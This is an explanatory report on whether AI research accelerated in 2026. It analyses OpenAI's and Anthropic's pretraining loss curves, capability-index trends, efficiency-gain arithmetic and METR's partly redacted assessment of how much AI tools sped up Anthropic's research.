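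In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw makes a related case from public information. gw starts from the claim that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, close to the date of METR's break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used chips it had been unable to use before in a few runs of increasing size. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are long enough for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

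If this explanation is right, the fall in loss should look ordinary when averaged over the whole period, and it does. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.143 in two and a half years. That is equivalent to effective compute growing 2.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year if the floor is 0.3, or 3.2-fold to 6.5-fold if it is 0.5. Larger runs probably account for some of this growth, so under most of these assumptions pretraining efficiency grew no faster than threefold a year. The average does not rule out a real change in 2026, but it can be explained without one.

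In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov suggests another way that compute affects the curves. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining older base models on more text and release the results as new models. If so, successive points on a curve may share most of a training run. Training a model well past the most efficient amount of data lowers its loss but uses a lot of compute, so the loss curve makes the training methods look better than they are.

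### Could the measurement have changed?

Part of the bend could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published values may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer encodes the same file in fewer tokens, a model of the same quality has a higher loss per token, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. Using 5% fewer tokens would raise a loss of 0.91 by almost 0.05, cancelling about two years of progress at the earlier rate. That would make the flat years look flatter than they were. But the switch came in 2024, so it cannot explain the decline in 2026.

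The choice of test text is a more serious concern. Companies have put more emphasis on code in recent years, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that a test on code would make this look like general progress. A developer that trains on a larger share of code will get a lower loss on code with the same methods and compute, possibly with a higher loss on other text. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also admits that it has little held-out data, but he doubts Ord's broader suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

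Some evidence from other models suggests that the choice of text used to measure perplexity matters little. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weights reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and the relation between perplexity and capability was much the same for all three. But those models came from different companies with similar priorities, so the result is weak evidence about a single company that may have changed its training mixture in a particular year.

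Details of the training recipe can also affect the loss. Kaplan, whose reply to OpenAI is covered next, lists several, including how quickly a developer reduces the step size at the end of a run and whether the model trains on additional objectives. According to 机器之心, he thinks such choices can worsen the loss without harming the finished model. If a company gave final loss low priority in 2024 and high priority in 2026, its loss would improve without any change its customers would notice.

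It is unclear whether AI tools caused the break, because nine months of data are too few to distinguish a lasting change from a burst. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This forecast does not include an estimate of how much AI contributed in 2026. If OpenAI mainly used up a backlog of research, its loss should fall more slowly in 2027 unless its training runs keep growing quickly.

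### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to OpenAI by publishing the pretraining losses of his company's models. 机器之心 gives the losses below. It places the launch of Fable 5.2 in September, but Anthropic's own announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dates from 9 November, so the table uses November:

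| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 – February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
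| Unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data and units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's loss of 0.237 against OpenAI's 0.761 therefore does not mean that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well. For example, if a token averages four characters, a loss of 1.0 per token equals 0.25 per character. The text matters too, because a file full of repeated patterns is easier to predict than an essay.

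Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

The values in the table are only weak evidence of a speed-up. The loss fell by 0.027 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by about 0.016 a year from then until Mythos Preview, and by 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. So the released models of 2026 improved a little faster than those of the preceding two years but more slowly than the earliest ones.

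If the series ends with the unreleased November model instead of Fable 5.2, the rate since April doubles to about 0.043 a year. But this comparison favours the recent period, because Anthropic had each older model for some time before its release date, whereas the three unreleased models appear on the curve as soon as they exist. In August, for example, Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, which came out in November. A curve that uses release dates up to 2026 and internal dates at the end will bend downwards even if progress is steady. METR avoids this problem by fitting only OpenAI's released models.

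### Equal loss, unequal capability

Pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan illustrates how large they can be with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. 机器之心 gives the scores alongside the losses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
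| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, but o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. The three Claude Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores rise by 10.5 points in eight months. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. With the floor at 0.3, the conversion used above gives GPT-4.5 1.3 to 1.6 times as much effective compute as o3, so judging efficiency by loss would rank the two models in the wrong order. Faisal quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

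The size of this effect is less certain than its existence. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the scores are better for comparing models within one company than across the two. Some of the gain may also come from using more compute when running the models.

Ivanov tried to estimate the effect across 19 open-weights models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. His regression predicts each model's capability score from its release date and the loss of its base model. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weights models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress came from something other than a lower pretraining loss. He is unsure whether the figure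 applies to the leading companies' closed models.

When any acceleration appears to begin depends on the measure. Measured by pretraining loss, OpenAI made almost no progress from 2023 to 2025 and then improved quickly. Measured by capability, it made large gains over the same period, and indices of finished models show no matching break in trend in early 2026. A researcher who extended Ho and colleagues' regression with OpenAI's losses would therefore have found that pretraining progress nearly stopped after 2023, even though efficiency in the broader sense was probably improving at a good pace. Comparing the 2026 slope with the one just before it measures any acceleration from an unusually low baseline.

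### Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP

On the day Anthropic published its curve, its co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind its models. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases much less. These totals include post-training, according to backslashN.

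Kaplan says algorithmic progress has been so fast in recent years that it has dominated the growth of capability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limits on its research. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it has been asking legislators to lower the compute threshold at which safety rules apply, but it also has training records to base the claim on.

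The limit is low compared with recent growth in training compute. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and if the largest runs had grown fivefold a year, they would have reached about 9.5 × 10^26 by the middle of 2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than about a ninth of that. The comparison with Anthropic's earlier models is rougher. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $20 million to $40 million to train, and Anthropic got as much computation per dollar as DeepSeek did at $2 per chip-hour, the model took roughly 1.2 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A 2026 model just under the limit would then have used four to eight times as much, growing two- to threefold a year.

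Slower growth in compute means better methods must explain more of the gain in capability. If an analyst had the right compute figure for a 2024 model but overestimated a 2026 model's compute threefold, the estimated efficiency gain between them would be three times too small. Over those two years, a true rate of 5.2-fold a year would look like threefold. An error of that size is plausible. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. Some of the difference may come from the number format, however, since he had assumed 8-bit numbers and now thinks Anthropic may have used 16-bit ones. A chip performs at least twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so the operation count for the same training run on the same chips can vary greatly with the format.

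The statement still isn't enough to calculate a rate. Anthropic did not say which models fall under the limit, and "most" allows for the strongest to exceed it. Nesov thinks Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5 probably did, and these models have the lowest losses on Anthropic's curve. Nobody outside the company can therefore match a loss with a training budget. Smaller models may also get part of their strength from larger ones. Nesov speculates that Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.8 partly by distilling a Mythos model, in which case Opus 4.8's compute total probably leaves out most of the compute that made it good.

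Nesov also guesses that the pretraining improvements that became available in 2026, after Anthropic had pretrained Fable 5, roughly triple effective compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, an equally good model would now take 10^26. If those improvements took a year of research, they match the old rate of threefold a year. If Anthropic found them in six months, the rate was ninefold a year.

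## Capability growth left over after compute is subtracted

Capability indices measure the finished model, so they include the post-training gains that pretraining loss misses. To estimate efficiency growth, analysts take an index's yearly growth, subtract the growth expected from extra training compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. For the industry's best models, this gives an efficiency gain of roughly eightfold a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with fourfold or less before. The estimate assumes that a given increase in compute still raises capability as much as it used to, which is doubtful. A second speed-up, from late 2025, is visible at Anthropic but not in the industry's overall record.

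### How the subtraction works

The method uses the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which capability is k × ln F + b, with F the training compute and b the quality of the methods. Suppose the best models' index rises by s a year while their compute grows by a factor g. Compute accounts for k × ln g of the rise. The remainder is the growth of b, and dividing it by k converts it back into an amount of compute:

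yearly efficiency gain = e^((s − k × ln g) / k)

The paper's central value for k is 0.168. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, which adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 to the index each year. If the index rises by 0.57 a year, 0.30 is left over. Dividing that by 0.168 gives about 1.8, and e^1.8 is about 6, which is the paper's sixfold yearly gain.

Suppose the index starts to climb twice as fast, by 1.13 a year, while compute still grows fivefold a year. The remainder is then 0.86, which implies an efficiency gain of about 170-fold a year, or a halving time of seven weeks. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take 6 × 10^23 a year later, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek used for V3. Even catch-up progress had a median rate of 16-fold a year in Scher's data.

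Efficiency would be improving 2.9 times as fast as before, measured in powers of ten. Cotra (2026) uses the same reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate that doubling overall progress would require efficiency to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The multiple depends on how much of past progress came from better methods. *My picture of the present in AI* offers guesses of 60% or 80% for that share, which would give a multiple of 2.7 or 2.3.

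A rate of 170-fold a year is hard to believe, and a change in k is a likelier explanation. The researchers estimated k from Llama models, which used very little reinforcement learning. Early reinforcement learning brought large gains with very little compute, so each operation used for it may have raised scores far more than one used for pretraining. If k had doubled to 0.336 along with the slope, the subtraction would again give sixfold a year.

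A higher k can count as an efficiency gain, depending on the reference model. A recipe with a higher k is a scale-dependent innovation relative to the old recipe, because its advantage grows with compute. Compared with a model from a few months earlier that already used reinforcement learning, it may show no gain. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. In that case k would fall back.

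The formula subtracts training compute but not the compute a model uses to answer, so gains from longer reasoning end up in the remainder as if they came from better methods. The remainder also depends on the index's scale, which is partly a convention. The index's builders have to assume how far apart to place easy and hard tests, and a different spacing can turn a straight line into a steepening one.

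### The break in 2024

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight curve shapes and found acceleration on three of four capability measures. The shapes were a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that keep steepening, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI judged each shape mainly by how well it predicted the next six months of scores.

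Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's measure of task length and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several steepening curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused reinforcement learning on these conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break in the trend. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may have sped up less.

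An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the scores of the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Refitting the lines to resampled data gave speed-ups of 1.3 to 3.1 times and break dates from March 2023 to August 2024.

That entire range of dates falls before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. This is partly because the fit's two lines have to meet at the break, so the fit can represent a sudden jump only by placing the break before it.

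In September 2026, Epoch AI drew separate trend lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models, without requiring the lines to meet. The record among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while the record among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models.

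Converting these slopes into efficiency gains requires k in ECI points. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the Rosetta Stone scale and 23.8 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 23 points. This conversion is rough because the two scales were fitted to different sets of scores. By this conversion, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points, and fivefold yearly growth in compute adds about 6.1 points a year.

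| Period | ECI points per year | Left after compute | Implied efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning records, March 2023 – February 2025 | 6 | about 0 | 1× |
| All records before April 2024 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.8× |
| Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, February 2024 – February 2025 | 11.2 | 5 | 3.7× |
| Reasoning records since September 2024 | 14 | 7.9 | 8× |
| All records, April 2024 – December 2025 | 15.5 | 9.3 | 12× |

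Methods must have improved over the two years covered by the first row, although the row implies they did not, because DeepSeek V3 scored 7 points more than GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute. The slope is low because GPT-4 was far ahead when it came out. Nearly a year later, Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. Starting from Claude 3 Opus instead gives 3.7-fold a year, close to the old threefold estimate, though that row uses only two models.

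The size of the speed-up after 2024 therefore depends on the starting point, which is somewhere between 1-fold and 4-fold a year. The newer rate is around 8-fold or 12-fold a year, but these figures are just as sensitive to k. The 8-fold rate becomes 34-fold with the value of k from the Llama 3.1 models and 4.4-fold with the value from Llama 2. Epoch AI has warned that relaxing the assumptions behind such estimates could change some of them by close to a factor of ten.

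None of this suggests a second break in 2026. The line for reasoning models is straight, and Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, was only half a point above it. Extended to September, the line reaches 165 to 166, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

### Mythos Preview as a jump or a trend

Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI and reports a slope ratio, the index's recent growth rate divided by its earlier one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend, and Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, was back on it.

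Anthropic attributed the gains in Mythos Preview to human research. In the first weeks of internal use, some people claimed that the model had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Epoch AI's public scores show much the same pattern. They don't include Mythos Preview but do include Fable 5, which has the same pretraining loss. A straight line from Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, rises by 12.9 points a year. The next table compares later models with an extension of that line.

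| Model | Release | ECI | Points above the earlier Claude line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 164 | 5 to 6 |

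The scores have margins of error of two or three points, so Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are barely distinguishable from the old trend line, but Fable 5 is clearly above it. If Anthropic's pace had doubled after Sonnet 4.5, Fable 5.1 would be almost 12 points above the line. Fable 5.1's actual position implies a pace about 1.5 times the old one, or 1.7 times if the estimate stops at Fable 5.

Training compute could explain much of the jump. Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. By the conversion above, a training run 3.5 times as large would produce that gap without better methods. Mythos and Fable belong to a tier above Opus, so a compute difference of that size is plausible, but Anthropic has not published the training compute for any of these models.

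The published ratios rose over the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports speed-up estimates of at least 1.5-fold from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7-fold from the one for a Haiku model. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models raise the estimate to about 1.9-fold and rule out a single step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, a reading that the public models alone could support.

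### METR's access to Anthropic's records

The 1.9-fold figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work but did not pay METR.

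Anthropic also gave METR the scores of its unreleased models and the date each became available to most employees. These dates put released and unreleased models on the same timeline, which is difficult for outside readers of Anthropic's loss curve to do. But METR did not request access to the unreleased models, so it could not run its own tests on them.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could report its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

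Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies only to well-specified tasks with clear results that can be graded. METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

On the AECI alone, METR's main analysis gave an estimate of 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analysis choices, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, move the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

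METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If that is right, the whole increase in the slope comes from the efficiency term, and the subtraction method can convert METR's range into efficiency gains. The next table uses a fixed k and fivefold annual compute growth in both periods.

| Recent slope compared with the earlier one | Yearly efficiency gain if the earlier rate was 6× | Yearly efficiency gain if the earlier rate was 3× |
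|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 8× | 4× |
| 1.4× | 23× | 9× |
| 1.9× | 120× | 34× |
| 2.9× | 3,600× | 510× |

The lower rows are implausible for the same reason as the 170-fold result. The figures would be somewhat smaller if Anthropic's training compute grew more slowly. For example, the 34-fold figure would fall to 18-fold if compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, which would be consistent with most of Anthropic's 2026 models having used less than 10^26 FLOP. METR's finding is good evidence that something other than training compute improved faster at Anthropic, but it doesn't show much about how much compute Anthropic now needs for a fixed capability, because k may have risen and models may be using more compute for each answer.

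Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. According to Brinsa, the public version of its August risk report described AI's boost to research as significant but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate of just under twofold, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

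### One speed-up at each company

When METR included models from all developers in the fit, the speed-up fell to 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later climb, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a comment posted to the 2024 thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report appeared. The industry's trend steepened in 2024 because OpenAI's slope roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, and for a while its models were the most capable available. Anthropic's slope showed no such change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's slope doubled once, so the industry has not sped up to four times its old pace. Anthropic's doubling could be the gain from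 large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year late.

This explanation fits the straight line of the industry record and METR's lower figure for all developers. It also explains a doubling without help from AI tools, which nobody credited for the 2024 break because programming agents were still too weak. It explains less well why Anthropic is now improving faster than the old frontier did. From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's ECI score rose by about 19 points a year, compared with 14 for the industry line. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic was already improving a little faster than OpenAI before either company's break, and it was still a little faster after both.

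OpenAI is a useful comparison because it also uses AI agents heavily. Its *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) lists an "OpenAI ECI" as a measure of research output, along with lines of code and numbers of experiments. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Epoch AI's public scores for OpenAI's models show no matching change in pace:

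| Models compared | Period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 – August 2025 | 15 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | August 2025 – April 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | August 2025 – April 2026 | 17 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | August 2025 – September 2026 | about 15 |

Calculating the rate with GPT-5.5 Pro instead of GPT-5.5 raises it from 12 to 17 points, but Pro uses more compute for each answer. Over the longest recent period, OpenAI's pace is the same as in its first year of reasoning models, even though its pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February. Faster progress in pretraining may have offset smaller gains from reinforcement learning in the index. The test is also weak, because a 1.4-fold speed-up that began in February would have added only about 4 points by September, not much more than the margin of error on one score.

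### How much came from AI tools

METR subjectively estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Much of the evidence behind the 80% estimate is redacted.

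One way to check the figure is to estimate how much more productive researchers would have to be to achieve it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally for finding better methods, so making efficiency improve two to three times as fast through labour alone would take four to nine times as much effective labour. She estimates that it would now take perhaps ten times as much, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

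In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Other estimates are lower. Kwa (2026) concluded that programming agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. He based this on Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Colleagues at METR disagreed with him. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had made employees even four times as fast at everything, including meetings.

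Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% credits AI with gains that came from chips. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute of training runs, but not in the compute that Anthropic uses for research. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

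If AI makes each researcher K times as productive, each chip becomes more valuable because researchers have more ideas to test on it. If extra chips cost the same as before, the company should increase its research compute K-fold too. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, and on a logarithmic scale 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI, 36% for research compute and 20% for everything else.

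Faster growth in research compute makes the acceleration easier to reconcile with the modest estimates of researchers' productivity. By the Rosetta Stone constants, a 1.9-fold increase in the index's slope implies that efficiency grew about 2.7 times as fast. If research compute kept growing at its old rate, researchers would have to be about six times as productive. If it rose in proportion to their productivity, 2.7 times would be enough, which is close to Kwa's lower bound.

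Tadepalli's weakest assumption is that extra compute costs no more than before. A company gets more research compute by buying chips or by taking them away from customers and training runs, and either could quickly become more expensive. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, the split would reach 80 to 20 in favour of AI only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds the second case hard to believe because Anthropic constantly decides how to allocate its chips. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, AI's share is lower still.

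Staff interviews give Tadepalli some support. One researcher told METR that code no longer held people back, and that only ideas and compute did. METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next year, but Tadepalli takes that as a sign that Anthropic can obtain more compute.

Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the productivity nor the chips. METR's 80% could then be right as a comparison with what would have happened without AI, and Tadepalli's 44% as a division among inputs. But Anthropic also gained a very large cluster of Amazon chips in the second half of 2025, about when its slope steepened, and companies order such clusters well in advance. Any research compute it would have had without AI lowers AI's share under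 both definitions. METR's public report gives no growth rate for research compute, which is the number that would help most to settle the question.
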